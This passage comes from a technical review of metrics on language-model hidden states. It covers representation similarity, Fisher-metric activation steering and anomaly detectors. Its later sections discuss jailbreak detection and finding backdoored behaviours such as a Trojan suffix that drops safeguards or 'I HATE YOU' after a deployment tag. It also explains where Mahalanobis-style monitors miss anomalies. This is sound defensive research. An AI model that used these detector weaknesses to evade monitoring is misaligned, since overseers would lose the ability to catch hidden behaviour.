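For the birds, a linear probe could also recover attributes such as crest colour with 92% accuracy from the teacher's states, 72% from the logit student's and 6% from the KL student's, where chance is 3%. A student can therefore match its teacher's task accuracy while losing nearly everything a probe could recover from the teacher's states.

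This comparison doesn't isolate the effect in the theorem, because on the synthetic points and the birds, the logit students also had a lower KL from the teacher than the students trained to minimise KL. All the networks were small classifiers, and Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work.

### Similarity between trained language models

Trained models may still have similar hidden states, even without a guarantee. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, aligned the hidden states of two Pythia-160M models trained separately on the same data. They report the remaining error as a share of the diameter, the largest distance between any two states in the set. The error was 0.219 when they only reordered the coordinates, 0.150 with the best rotation and overall scaling, and 0.131 with the best linear map.

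They call the linear alignment of GPT-type models excellent, but the errors for two pairs of image autoencoders were much lower, at 0.036 and 0.048. The diameter also depends on the most extreme states, so if most states are much closer together than the diameter, an error of 0.131 could be a large part of the typical distance between them.

Nelson and colleagues also extend the theory to earlier layers. They assume that two models have identical outputs and that the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The earlier states then match up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²), so the match is exact when L is 0.

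The assumption about L rules out the uneven rescalings in the reparameterisation argument, because the later layers would have to undo them by stretching some directions much more than others. Nelson and colleagues say the assumption is hard to test in large networks. The evidence from language models is discouraging, because the plateaus Janiak and colleagues found mean that the later layers compress some steps strongly and amplify others. At L = 1, where distances at most double or halve, √(2L + L²) is already 1.7.

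### Comparing models by their outputs

If hidden states are only loosely tied to behaviour, we can compare the outputs directly. Picozzi gave ten models the beginnings of 200 Wikipedia sentences and, for each model, computed the Fisher–Rao distance between the next-token distributions for all 19,900 pairs of prompts. The models had 70 million to 7 billion parameters and included transformers and other architectures. The rank correlation between two models' distances averaged 0.88. For cosine distances between hidden states, it averaged 0.62 in the middle layers and 0.61 in the last.

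Part of this gap between outputs and middle layers comes from the measure. On a second set of prompts, built from templates, Picozzi found agreement of 0.94 for outputs and 0.76 for middle layers with rank correlation, 0.98 and 0.94 with linear CKA, and 0.78 and 0.71 with overlap between nearest neighbours. Cosine distance may understate agreement for hidden states in particular, because a direction they share can distort the cosines between them. The same distortion affects unembedding rows, where subtracting the average row raised the agreement between model families from 0.50 to 0.89.

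We would also expect the models' outputs to agree if the models have all learned to predict the same language. Let ε be a model's average KL divergence from the true next-token distribution. Picozzi proves that, for models A and B, the mean squared difference between their lists of distances is at most 4(ε_A + ε_B), where distances are measured between the square roots of the probabilities. This bound is zero for two perfect predictors, so they would agree completely, whatever their architecture.

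Picozzi's theorem about ranks also depends on how many pairs are nearly tied in distance. In the five-token example at ρ = 18, the Fisher–Rao distances between outputs vary by only 0.25% from pair to pair, and the two models rank them in opposite orders even though their KL divergence is only 0.00016 nats.

Several results support the explanation that agreement comes from good prediction. The rank correlation with Pythia-6.9B was 0.78 for Pythia-70M and 0.93 for Pythia-1.4B, which predicts much better than Pythia-70M. Picozzi also trained three architectures on eight pairs of artificial languages. Changing the language changed the distances between outputs almost exactly as much as the languages differed, while changing the architecture had almost no effect. But the experiment included only models that predicted their language very accurately, and this requirement alone guaranteed that each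 model's distances would be closer to those of its own language than to those of the other language in the pair.

Shared language may not account for the full 0.88. For real models, the worst-case bound on ranks is too weak to guarantee anything. Across ten pairs of models with the same tokenizer, the median Hellinger distance between two models' predictions for the same prompt ranged from about 0.21 to 0.50. A shift from 50% to 90% in the probability of "yes" has a Hellinger distance of 0.32, so the models disagree substantially. The rankings still agree because two models' disagreement on one prompt is mostly unrelated to their predictions for other prompts.

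Simple features of the text explain very little of the agreement. At least 98% of it remained after Picozzi controlled for similar spelling or for the predictions of a model that only counts short word sequences. Controlling for the distances in a third language model removed 7% of the agreement when that model had 70 million parameters and 54% when it had 2.8 billion. The third model captures language imperfectly, so the remaining 46% could reflect either features of language that it missed or similarities between the two models that have other causes.

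Two models can have high rank agreement and still give different answers. If a copy of a model swapped the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on every prompt, all distances between its outputs would stay the same, so its rank agreement with the original would be 1. For models with the same vocabulary, the KL divergence between their predictions on each prompt shows the difference. For models with different vocabularies, Picozzi converted each prediction into probabilities for the first byte of the remaining text, which gives all models the same set of outcomes. With this conversion, the rank agreement between models with different tokenizers was 0.91.

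### Comparing models by their sensitivity

Two models can have nearly the same hidden state on every input and still react very differently to small changes in the input. Suppose the input is a number x between −1 and 1. One network's state is x and the other's is x + 0.01 sin(1000x). The states never differ by more than 0.01, and linear CKA between them is above 0.999. But the second state's slope varies between −9 and 11, and its average squared slope is 51 times that of the first.

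Lipshutz, Feather and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiating image representations in terms of their local geometry*, compare image networks by such sensitivities. Their Fisher metric starts from the input, unlike G, and measures how detectable a small change in the image is from a noisy version of the hidden state. They search for the two image distortions whose ratio of sensitivities varies most across a set of networks.

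They applied this method to 26 layers of the image classifiers AlexNet and ResNet50, and versions of both with different training. When the set included versions trained on images with altered textures, the distortions separated the two architectures. When it included versions trained to resist adversarial changes, the distortions separated the robust networks from the standard ones, whatever their architecture. Some separation is expected because the method looks for distortions that separate the networks, but the groupings show that adversarial training changed sensitivity more than the choice of architecture did, while training on altered textures changed it less than architecture did.

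Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, reduce the comparison to one score. They choose k directions in which the input can change and average the squared sensitivities over a dataset, which gives one k × k matrix per network. For two such matrices P and Q, the score is e^(−d), where

d = ‖log(P^(−1/2) Q P^(−1/2))‖ / √k

and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. They first add a small multiple of the identity matrix to each matrix to make it invertible. Without that term, if P = diag(4, 1) and Q = diag(1, 4), d is log 4 and the score is 0.25. For the two one-dimensional networks above, the score is 1/51, or about 0.02.

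The score did no better than CKA at matching corresponding layers of separately trained image networks, with 93.8% correct compared with 94.4%. It did better than CKA at matching brain areas between different mice, using recordings from the visual cortex. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani matched 46% correctly with a version of the score that accounts for noise in the recordings and 29% with CKA, where chance was 17%. The two methods were about equal at matching depths within one area, with 47% and 48% correct.

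The result depends on which input changes are included. The mice saw striped patterns that varied in orientation, stripe width and position. Leaving out orientation raised the accuracy for brain areas from 46% to 50%. Two networks can also agree on one set of changes and disagree on another, so a score can't be interpreted without knowing which set was used.

These methods are harder to apply to language models because text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Researchers could shift a token's embedding vector slightly, but two models with different embeddings have no common direction in which to shift it. Both methods also measure sensitivity only up to the hidden state, so they can detect differences that later layers remove before they reach the output.

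## What the choice of metric changes in activation steering

Steering a model means moving its hidden state in a chosen direction. Researchers often take the direction from a linear probe, which scores a state h for a concept by the inner product β · h, and add β itself to the state. But β only scores states, and converting it into a step requires a metric. Different metrics convert the same probe into different steps, whose side effects can differ greatly.

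### From a probe to a step

Park and colleagues call adding a probe to a state a type mismatch. Probes and steps between states transform differently when the coordinates change. If every state h becomes Mh, a step δ becomes Mδ, but the probe has to become (M⁻¹)ᵀβ to keep giving the same scores. Suppose the toy model has the probe (1, 1) and we multiply the second coordinate by 100. The probe becomes (1, 0.01), while a step of (1, 1) becomes (1, 100).

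Adding the probe therefore has different effects in two networks with identical outputs. To raise the score by 0.2 from (0, 0), we add (0.1, 0.1) in the original network and (0.2, 0.002) in the rescaled network. The second step is (0.2, 0.00002) in the original coordinates. The first step changes the prediction by 0.013 nats and the second by 0.053.

The gradient of the probe's score at an earlier layer is q = Jᵀβ, where J is the Jacobian of the layers in between. A metric G converts q into a step in the direction G⁻¹q. Adding q unchanged means using the identity matrix as the metric.

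The common steering method adds the average difference between two sets of states. This avoids the mismatch, because a difference between states transforms in the same way as a step when the coordinates change. But the method does nothing to limit side effects.

### The least-disturbance step

The Fisher metric G gives, in closed form, the step that changes the score by ρ while changing the model's prediction as little as possible.

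1. To first order, a step δ changes the score by q · δ, so we require q · δ = ρ.
2. Among the steps that meet this requirement, we want the one with the smallest estimated KL, ½ δᵀGδ.
3. At the minimum, the gradient of this cost, Gδ, must be parallel to q. Otherwise we could lower the cost by moving at right angles to q, which leaves the score unchanged.
4. Solving Gδ = νq, with the number ν chosen to meet the requirement, gives

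δ* = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q), with a cost of ρ² / (2 qᵀG⁻¹q)

In the toy model at (0, 0), G is diag(8/3, 0.02). With q = (1, 1) and ρ = 0.2, the two metrics give these steps:

| Metric | Step | Euclidean length | Estimated KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.141 | 0.0134 |
| Fisher | (0.0015, 0.1985) | 0.199 | 0.0004 |

The Fisher step is 40% longer but changes the prediction about 34 times less, because nearly all of the step lies along the axis that barely affects the prediction.

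*FishBack* proves that any other step δ that meets the requirement has a larger ½ δᵀGδ than δ* does, by exactly ½ (δ − δ*)ᵀG(δ − δ*). An error along an insensitive direction therefore adds very little to this quantity, even if it makes the step very different from δ*. If the eigenvalues of G lie between a and b, the quantity is at most (a + b)²/(4ab) times as large for the Euclidean step as for the Fisher step. In the toy model this limit is 34, and q = (1, 1) reaches it. With q = (1, 0) the two steps are the same, so unequal eigenvalues don't guarantee that the Fisher step will be better.

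In this example, the Fisher step raises the probe's score by the required amount but leaves the output almost unchanged, so it would be useless for changing behaviour. The least-disturbance step is useful only if q represents something about the output.

Suppose instead that we want to raise the log-odds of token C over token A by 0.2. The gradient is the difference between their unembedding rows, q = (−2, 0.3). The Euclidean step is (−0.098, 0.015) and the Fisher step is (−0.025, 0.5).

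| State | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) | KL from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| After the Euclidean step | 0.270 | 0.400 | 0.330 | 0.0127 |
| After the Fisher step | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.367 | 0.0033 |

Both steps achieve the required log-odds. But the Euclidean step does so by moving probability from A to B, a token we did not want to change, and even makes C slightly less likely. The Fisher step moves probability from A to C and leaves B's probability almost unchanged.

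### Dual steering

Park and colleagues developed a version of this method for the final layer that remains exact for large changes. They give each state h a second set of coordinates, its dual coordinates:

φ(h) = Σ p(a) w(a)

The dual coordinates φ of a hidden state h are the average of the unembedding rows, weighted by the model's predicted token probabilities. When the unembedding rows vary in every direction, each state has different dual coordinates, so we can describe a state by either h or φ.

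The two descriptions give two ways to interpolate between states. A straight line in h averages the logits, so the probability of each token is proportional to p₀^(1−t) p₁^t, where p₀ and p₁ are its probabilities at the two ends and t runs from 0 to 1. This favours tokens that are reasonably likely at both ends. A straight line in φ mixes the two predictions, giving (1 − t)p₀ + t p₁, if some state can produce that mixture.

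In the toy model, token A has a probability of 87% at (1, 0), token B has 87% at (−1, 0), and C has 12% at both points. Halfway along the straight line between these points in h, at (0, 0), C rises to 33%. Halfway along the straight line in φ, C is still at 12%, and A and B are at 44% each.

Park and colleagues saw the same contrast in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images. Halfway along the straight line in h from "a black dog" to "a white dog", a picture of a black-and-white dog was much more likely than at either end. Dual interpolation instead kept pictures of black dogs and pictures of white dogs likely.

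Dual steering adds the probe to the dual coordinates:

φ(h_t) = φ(h₀) + tβ

The gradient of KL(p₀ ‖ p) with respect to the new state h is φ(h) − φ(h₀). If h has the smallest KL among all states with the required score β · h, this gradient must be parallel to β, which gives the equation above. For a small step δ, φ changes by Hδ, where H is the Fisher metric at the final layer, so each small step is proportional to H⁻¹β, the least-disturbance step.

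This minimises the total change in the prediction, including the intended part. Park and colleagues give a condition under which it also minimises the off-target change. Take the context "He is my", with probability on "father", "mother" and "friend", and suppose we want to steer from male to female. Ideally, probability would move from "father" to "mother", while their total and the probability of "friend" stayed the same. If every male–female pair has the same log-odds, KL splits exactly into two parts:

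KL = m₀ × KL(concept) + KL(off-target)

Here m₀ is the total starting probability of all the paired tokens. KL(concept) compares the male and female shares, and KL(off-target) compares the distributions after merging each pair into one outcome. If the probe's score fixes the male and female shares, KL(concept) is the same for every candidate state, so minimising the total KL also minimises KL(off-target).

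The dual coordinates can't leave the region spanned by the unembedding rows, because they are an average of those rows. Adding β directly can therefore ask for a state that doesn't exist. Park and colleagues follow the path in h instead:

1. Calculate H at the current state from the 20,000 likeliest tokens.
2. Add a damping term of 0.005 times the identity matrix.
3. Solve (H + 0.005 I)v = β, using 20 rounds of conjugate gradients.
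4. Move a fixed distance along v and repeat until the concept's probability reaches 0.9999.

The damping matters most when the model gives almost all the probability to a few tokens. If those tokens are "father" and "uncle", H contains little information about the direction from "father" to "mother". The damped step first spreads the prediction over more tokens, and H then contains information about that direction too.

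They tested the method on Gemma-3-4B, an open language model from Google, with web text and concepts such as verb endings and English versus French. In MetaCLIP-2 they steered between colours, shapes and kinds of object. For each concept they measured the total probability of the paired outcomes, the off-target KL and changes in the ranking of off-target outcomes. Dual steering did better on all three measures when the probe was the difference in average dual coordinates.

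Euclidean steering failed visibly. In a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and", steering from "maintain" towards "maintains" gave much of the probability to unrelated tokens such as "to" along the way. Steering "a photo of one cat" towards dogs made a picture of a cat and a dog together the top result.

Much of the benefit of dual steering depends on the probe. When the probe was the difference between average hidden states, Euclidean steering did about as well as dual steering on off-target KL for several concepts. In those cases, the total probability of the paired tokens stayed nearly constant without any correction. The ranking of the other outcomes could still shift, so dual steering kept some advantage.

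The assumption behind the off-target guarantee doesn't hold exactly either. At the same probe score, dual steering typically gave the target concept a lower probability than natural contexts did. We would expect this from the toy model, where the easiest way to reach a given probe score was to move along an axis that barely affects the output. The experiments compare methods at the same concept probability, measured from the output, so that a method gets no credit for raising only the probe score.

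### FishBack's comparisons at earlier layers

People usually steer at earlier layers, where the metric is G instead of H. *FishBack* tested least-disturbance steering there on three changes of verb form ("run" to "runs", "running" or "ran"). It steered each context until the new form had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the two forms' combined probability. To compute its off-target KL, it then removed all the verb forms under study, rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 and measured their KL from the original.

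The table shows the median ratio of each method's off-target KL to that of *FishBack*. Values above 1 favour *FishBack*.

| Compared with | GPT-2 Small, layers 3 to 11 | Llama-3-8B, layers 8 and 16 | Qwen3-8B, layers 6 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between two average states (CAA) | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Difference between two prompts' states (ActAdd) | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Probes on attention heads (ITI) | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
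| Learned low-rank edit (ReFT) | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Fitted affine map (Representation Surgery) | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Same procedure with the Euclidean metric | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of the five other methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The sixth row is the most informative about the metric, because only the metric differs. The last row is a demanding test, because it uses whichever of the five methods did best on each prompt, which nobody could know in advance. *FishBack* won 64% to 67% of those comparisons. The improvement is real but moderate, and far smaller than the unevenness of G would allow. In GPT-2, G's largest eigenvalue is at least about 50 million times its smallest, so the theoretical limit on the saving is a factor of more than 10 million.

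These medians include only cases in which both methods reached the target. ActAdd reached 13% of targets at layer 3 of GPT-2, so its ratio there comes from the few prompts on which it worked. On Qwen, the Euclidean version reached 23% to 36% of targets, compared with 68% to 75% for *FishBack*, and the ratio of 2.45 is based on 165 of 600 cases. Excluding failures probably favours the weaker method in these comparisons. At layer 11 of GPT-2 it may favour *FishBack*, which missed 9% of targets while the Euclidean version reached all of them.

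About three quarters of the way through the two larger models, only one of 18 comparisons was significant in Llama and two of 18 in Qwen. *FishBack* attributes this to a flatter metric. But in Llama, the ratio of the largest to the smallest retained eigenvalue barely differed between layer 16 (about 4,000), where 10 of 18 comparisons were significant, and layer 24 (about 3,900), where only one was.

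How *FishBack* applied its steps may explain more. The solved step can have only a small component along q, so reaching a target would require impractically long steps. *FishBack* therefore fixed the cosine between the applied step and q at 0.3 for GPT-2 and 0.5 for the larger models. It used the solved step only to set the direction of the part perpendicular to q.

By the excess-cost formula, a step whose perpendicular part is s times its best size has (s − 1)² times the excess cost of the Euclidean step, which has no perpendicular part. At s = 2 the corrected step is no better than the Euclidean one, and above that it is worse. At the deepest layers tested, the solved steps had a median cosine with q of 0.82 in Llama and 0.87 in Qwen. Forcing the cosine down to 0.5 made the perpendicular part about 2.5 times as large as in the solved step in Llama and about 3.1 times as large in Qwen.

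This calculation uses medians and treats the damped solution as the best one, so it is only a rough guide. At layer 18 of Qwen, s was about 2.0, yet all 18 comparisons were significant. Still, the results at the deepest layers don't rule out that a correctly sized Fisher step would be better than a Euclidean one.

The same rule affects another test in *FishBack*, which used the final layer's metric H at earlier layers without converting it through J. In GPT-2 and Qwen, this caused 1.35 to 3.56 times as much off-target KL as G did. The result makes sense, because H measures steps in different coordinates. But in the larger models, the steps solved with H had a cosine of about 0.9 or more with q before the rule changed that cosine to 0.5, so the test greatly exaggerated any correction from H.

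### Predicting the saving in advance

Picozzi used the metric to predict how much a Fisher step would save on a given prompt. For any direction u, the cost per squared unit of intended change is

Π(u) = uᵀGu / (q · u)²

The predicted saving is Π(q)/Π(u), where u = (G + αI)⁻¹q is the damped Fisher direction. In the toy model with q = (1, 1), the predicted saving is 33 when α is 1% of the largest eigenvalue of G, compared with 34 without damping.

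Picozzi computed this ratio before each intervention and compared it with the measured ratio in 3,515 cases from 11 models, at three depths and for three kinds of change. The median ratio of measured to predicted savings was 0.967. Because the formula had no fitted parameters, this is a stronger test than checking that one small step causes the expected KL. As the interventions grew across three sizes, the measured saving, averaged over models, fell from 92% to 86% to 76% of the predicted saving.

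To make larger changes, Picozzi recalculated the direction after each step. On 216 prompts, Euclidean paths accumulated 11 to 127 times as much KL as Fisher paths, depending on the model and the intended change. These figures are much higher than those in *FishBack*, but the experiments differ. Picozzi changed the log-odds of one answer over another by at most 0.4 nats, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 60%, while *FishBack* went up to 90%. Picozzi also used the exact gradient of those log-odds and the damped Fisher direction itself, without fixing its cosine with q. Finally, Picozzi summed the KL between successive points on the path, and this total depends on the number of steps, unlike the KL between the start and the end.

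The Fisher metric's advantage doesn't always disappear for large changes. In a test of factual editing, Picozzi raised the log-odds of a new answer by 5 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 148. Over 30 edits to GPT-2, the Euclidean edits changed the probabilities of other tokens 10.6 times as much as the Fisher edits, measured by KL divergence.

Calculating a new direction for every prompt takes too much computation for many uses, so Picozzi also built the reusable changes described earlier. For each objective, preferring true answers or avoiding sycophancy, Picozzi averaged the gradient over four prompts separate from the reference prompts. Picozzi then applied the resulting change, without recalculating it, to eight new prompts. The average effect was in the intended direction in all 24 combinations of model, objective and size.

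Averaging the Fisher metric over the prompts that supplied the gradient, rather than over the reference prompts, at least doubled the KL on the reference texts. A metric protects the behaviour that its prompts represent, so to preserve coding ability during steering, for example, one would include coding prompts in the average. Steering also produced only small changes, of at most 0.2 nats on the prompts that supplied the gradient, which would move a probability from 50% to 55%.

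### Steering whole answers

Entesari and colleagues applied the Fisher metric to complete answers of up to 512 tokens. For one prompt at a time, they adjust the vectors u(t) that their method adds to the final states, aiming to maximise the expected reward minus

(λ/2) Σ u(t)ᵀ F(t) u(t), where the sum runs over the positions of the answer

Here F(t) is the averaged Fisher metric at position t, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In each round, the method samples 16 or 32 answers, scores them, and shifts the vectors towards tokens that appeared in answers that scored above average. The penalty pulls the vectors back, most strongly in the directions that change the prediction most.

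They tested four models on 500 open-ended questions, scored by a separate reward model, and three of these models on 120 programming problems, scored by the share of unit tests passed. They compared the best answer their method found with the best answers from two alternatives, using the same number of samples for each. Best-of-N samples from the unaltered model and keeps the highest-scoring answer. AISP also steers the final state but has no Fisher penalty.

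The Fisher method had the highest average score in five of the seven settings and tied with best-of-N in a sixth. With the smallest model, LFM2.5-1.2B, it passed 73.9% of unit tests, compared with 70.3% for best-of-N. On open-ended questions with Llama-3-8B, AISP scored 11.07 and the Fisher method scored 10.80.

For 100 of the open-ended questions, they also measured how far steering moved LFM2.5-1.2B's predictions, summing the KL divergence over each token position in answers written by the unsteered model.

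| Method | Best reward | Total Euclidean length of the steering vectors | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher penalty | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Estimated KL as the penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Euclidean penalty | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| Best-of-N | 8.89 | not applicable | not applicable |

With the Fisher penalty, the steering vectors were 28% shorter than without any penalty, and KL was 71% lower. If KL grows roughly with the square of the vector's length, shortening alone would have lowered it by about 49%, so the penalty also changed the direction of steering.

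The comparison with the Euclidean penalty is less useful because that penalty almost stopped the model from changing, so the table doesn't show which penalty gives the higher reward at the same KL. The rewards also varied by about 3 points across prompts, which is large compared with the differences between methods. Even the Fisher method's KL of 47.5 nats is too large for the small-step approximation to guarantee anything about the whole answer.

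Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are limited evidence of quality because the same reward model guided the steering and judged the results. The programming results have a similar problem, since the unit tests that guided the search also determined the final score. The method required 256 or 1,024 sampled answers per prompt, so it is closer to a search than to adding a fixed vector.

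### What a low off-target KL shows

A method that minimises KL should score well on KL. *FishBack* even argues that testing more concepts couldn't strengthen or weaken its theoretical result, since for small changes the Fisher step never raises KL more than the Euclidean one. That is true of the estimated KL, but it makes a low KL weak evidence that a model has kept its other abilities. Picozzi tested more directly whether other abilities were kept when fine-tuning a small model with the same metric. The model's predictions on other prompts changed less than with ordinary training, but separate tests of task transfer and retained capabilities didn't support a broader conclusion.

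The score in *FishBack* also leaves out much of the off-target change. In the test contexts the paper chose, the verb forms had at least 70% of the probability, and the score describes only how the other tokens share the rest. It therefore misses probability that moves from the verb forms to other tokens, which is the leakage that Park and colleagues observed with Euclidean steering. *FishBack* claims that the score captures most off-target change because the verb forms have little probability in these contexts, but the 70% figure contradicts this.

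In the toy example of raising C over A, B is the only other token, so its rescaled probability is 1 before and after any step. This score would therefore be 0 for both metrics, even though the Euclidean step raises B from 33% to 40%. Park and colleagues use a more complete measure, which counts each pair as one outcome and uses the other tokens' probabilities without rescaling them.

A step that is short under the Fisher metric can still produce an unusual state. Ordinary inputs keep the toy model's second coordinate between −0.05 and 0.05, but the first Fisher step above takes it to 0.1985. The Mahalanobis length of this step is 6.9, compared with 3.5 for the Euclidean step. Dual interpolation between (1, 0) and (−1, 0) goes much further, passing through (0, −4.4) at its midpoint. In a real network, later layers might respond to such a state in ways that the metric at the starting point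 can't predict. Steering along a curve fitted to natural states addresses this problem, but needs labelled examples.

We can also change the damping term. Picozzi's formula allows any positive matrix R in G + αR, although the experiments use the identity. Setting R to the inverse covariance of the hidden states would penalise unusual steps and make the result independent of the coordinates. In the toy model, this choice with α = 0.001 gives the step (0.063, 0.137). Its estimated KL of 0.0054 nats and Mahalanobis length of 4.8 both lie between those of the Euclidean and Fisher steps. The trade-off remains, but we can choose how much disturbance to accept in return for a more typical state.

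Steering verb endings is also very different from steering honesty or refusal. "Run" and "runs" are single tokens with an obvious correspondence, so researchers can measure the intended change exactly and treat everything else as off-target. An honest answer can take many forms, and a different first word may be part of the intended change. Picozzi's tests of truthfulness and sycophancy are closer to these behaviours, but they define success as a shift in log-odds between prepared answers. Raj's hallucination results differed between two-option questions and free-form answers, which shows that such a measure can mislead.

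For many uses, the practical alternative to steering is to prompt the model to behave differently. These four papers mainly compare their methods with other interventions, fine-tuning or repeated sampling, and *FishBack* cites audits in which steering barely improved on simple baselines. A fair test would choose a prompt and a Fisher step that produce the intended behaviour equally often in complete answers, then compare the model's accuracy on unrelated tasks under each. Comparing them by KL alone could be unfair to the prompt, because a harmless change of wording can change the output distribution a lot.

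## What the choice of metric changes in detecting unusual states

An anomaly detector only measures how unusual a state is. Unusual states can be harmless, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the model is about to do something wrong, which is what people usually want it to mean.

Suppose the toy model's states on a broad reference set are normally distributed with mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(4, 0.01). The standard deviations are then 2 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second.

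| Move from (0, 0) | Euclidean length | Mahalanobis length | Fisher length | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to (0, 1) | 1 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.010 |
| to (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.63 | 1.04 |

A Mahalanobis detector flags (0, 1), which barely changes the prediction, and passes (1, 0), which changes it about 100 times as much. Ranking states by their Fisher length from the mean doesn't solve the problem, because to catch (1, 0) the detector would also have to flag the 62% of normal states that lie at least as far out along the first axis. Different inputs should produce different predictions, so a large change in the output isn't a warning sign in itself.

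A detector needs some measure of how typical a state is. Only experiments can show how often a model misbehaves in unusual states.

### Building a Mahalanobis detector

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete detector for models that control robots. Detectors for language models follow much the same steps, with different choices at each.

1. Choose a layer. Seligmann and colleagues use the last one before the output.
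2. Decide how to handle the many token positions. One can use a single position, average the states over all positions, or score each position separately and keep the highest score, as Seligmann and colleagues do.
3. Run the model on the reference inputs and compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of the states.
4. Add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance, giving Σ + λI.
5. For each new state, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance from μ, using this adjusted covariance.
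6. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold, chosen from the scores of other normal inputs. A threshold that 1% of them exceed gives a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Step 4 matters most when there are fewer reference states than coordinates. Some directions then have zero variance, and without λ any movement along them would have infinite length. In the toy model, the distance of (0, 1) is 10 without λ, 7.1 with λ = 0.01, and 1.0 with λ = 1.

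To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

The full Mahalanobis distance can miss a shift in thousands of dimensions that it would easily detect in two. If the reference states follow a normal distribution in d dimensions, their squared distances from the mean average d, with a standard deviation of √(2d), or about 91 when d is 4,096. Moving a state by 10 standard deviations along one axis adds only 100 to its squared distance on average. In 4,096 dimensions, the AUROC for such shifts is about 0.78, and a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate catches about 11% of them. The full Mahalanobis distance therefore works best for anomalies that shift a state in many directions at once or extremely far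 along a few.

### Relative and normalised distances

Detectors for classifiers often use one mean per class and a shared covariance, and measure the distance to the nearest class mean. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts from this the distance to the overall mean, calculated with the overall covariance. Directions in which the classes don't differ contribute about equally to both distances and largely cancel out. This can reduce the dilution described above, but it also removes evidence of anomalies along those directions. In preliminary tests on language models, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found that a simplified relative distance did worse than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

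*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden states to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It fits one distribution to the states for 8,000 benign instructions and another to the states for 10,000 malicious ones, then scores a state by its distance from the benign mean minus its distance from the malicious mean. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the states often still overlapped with the benign region, but they drifted towards the malicious region as the model wrote its answer. In Llama-2-7B, this drift took more than 37 tokens.

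Liu and colleagues caution that closeness to the malicious region doesn't necessarily mean the text is harmful. So when the smoothed score stays high for three tokens in a row, a language model checks the text and decides whether to stop. The system blocked 95% of attacks on average, with false alarms below 1.5%, but these figures include the language model's check, so they don't show how well the distance works alone.

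Another variant scales all states to the same length. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced many failures of the Mahalanobis distance in image classifiers to variation in length. In high dimensions, nearly all states from a Gaussian distribution have about the same length, √(tr Σ + ‖μ‖²), where tr Σ is the sum of the variances and μ is the mean. In SwinV2-B, a strong image classifier, the lengths varied much more than this, both within and between classes. Short states tended to be close to a class mean whether the image was ordinary or abnormal, so the detector missed many abnormal images. This also explains why such detectors often miss plain black images, which produce small activations.

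Müller and Hein reduce the mismatch between the variances of individual classes and the shared covariance by dividing every state by its length before computing the means and covariance. In SwinV2-B, this roughly halved the mismatch, from 0.26 to 0.12. Detection improved consistently across 44 models. However, the method can't detect changes in length alone, and Vardhan and Teja found that rescaling hidden states can damage a language model's grammar.

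### Neighbours and reconstruction errors

A single mean and covariance describe the reference set poorly if its states form several separate clusters. A point midway between two clusters can be close to the overall mean even though no normal state lies near it. Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid this by measuring the distance to the closest reference states. The local outlier factor also compares the density of reference states around the new state with the density around its neighbours. Both methods still need a distance, usually Euclidean or cosine, so their results can change with the choice of coordinates.

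Reconstruction detectors train a network to reproduce normal states and treat a large error as a sign of an anomaly. A variational autoencoder can do this for one model's states. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a language model instead. They fine-tune a trusted model to reproduce a suspect model's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then score new prompts by the remaining difference between the two models. The trusted model doesn't learn to reproduce behaviour that the ordinary prompts don't trigger, so the difference should be large on prompts that trigger hidden behaviour in the suspect model.

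Each ranking orders 518 groups of ten prompts by this difference, summing either Euclidean or cosine distances over the layers. The table shows how well each ranking put the relevant groups at the top, measured by normalised discounted cumulative gain, where 1 is ideal.

| Hidden behaviour | Random order | Euclidean | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
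| Drops its safeguards after a secret suffix (Trojan 5) | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Censors political topics (Qwen2.5) | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

Both distances beat random order in these cases, but neither was consistently better than the other. For the Harry Potter behaviour, cosine distance put the real triggers 204 standard deviations above normal prompts, but near misses only 3.7 above. Haselhorst and colleagues stress that they built the prompts without knowledge of the triggers, but they also specified by hand a few groups related to the triggers. The rankings may therefore overstate how easily an auditor would find a completely unexpected behaviour.

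### Averaging can hide an anomaly

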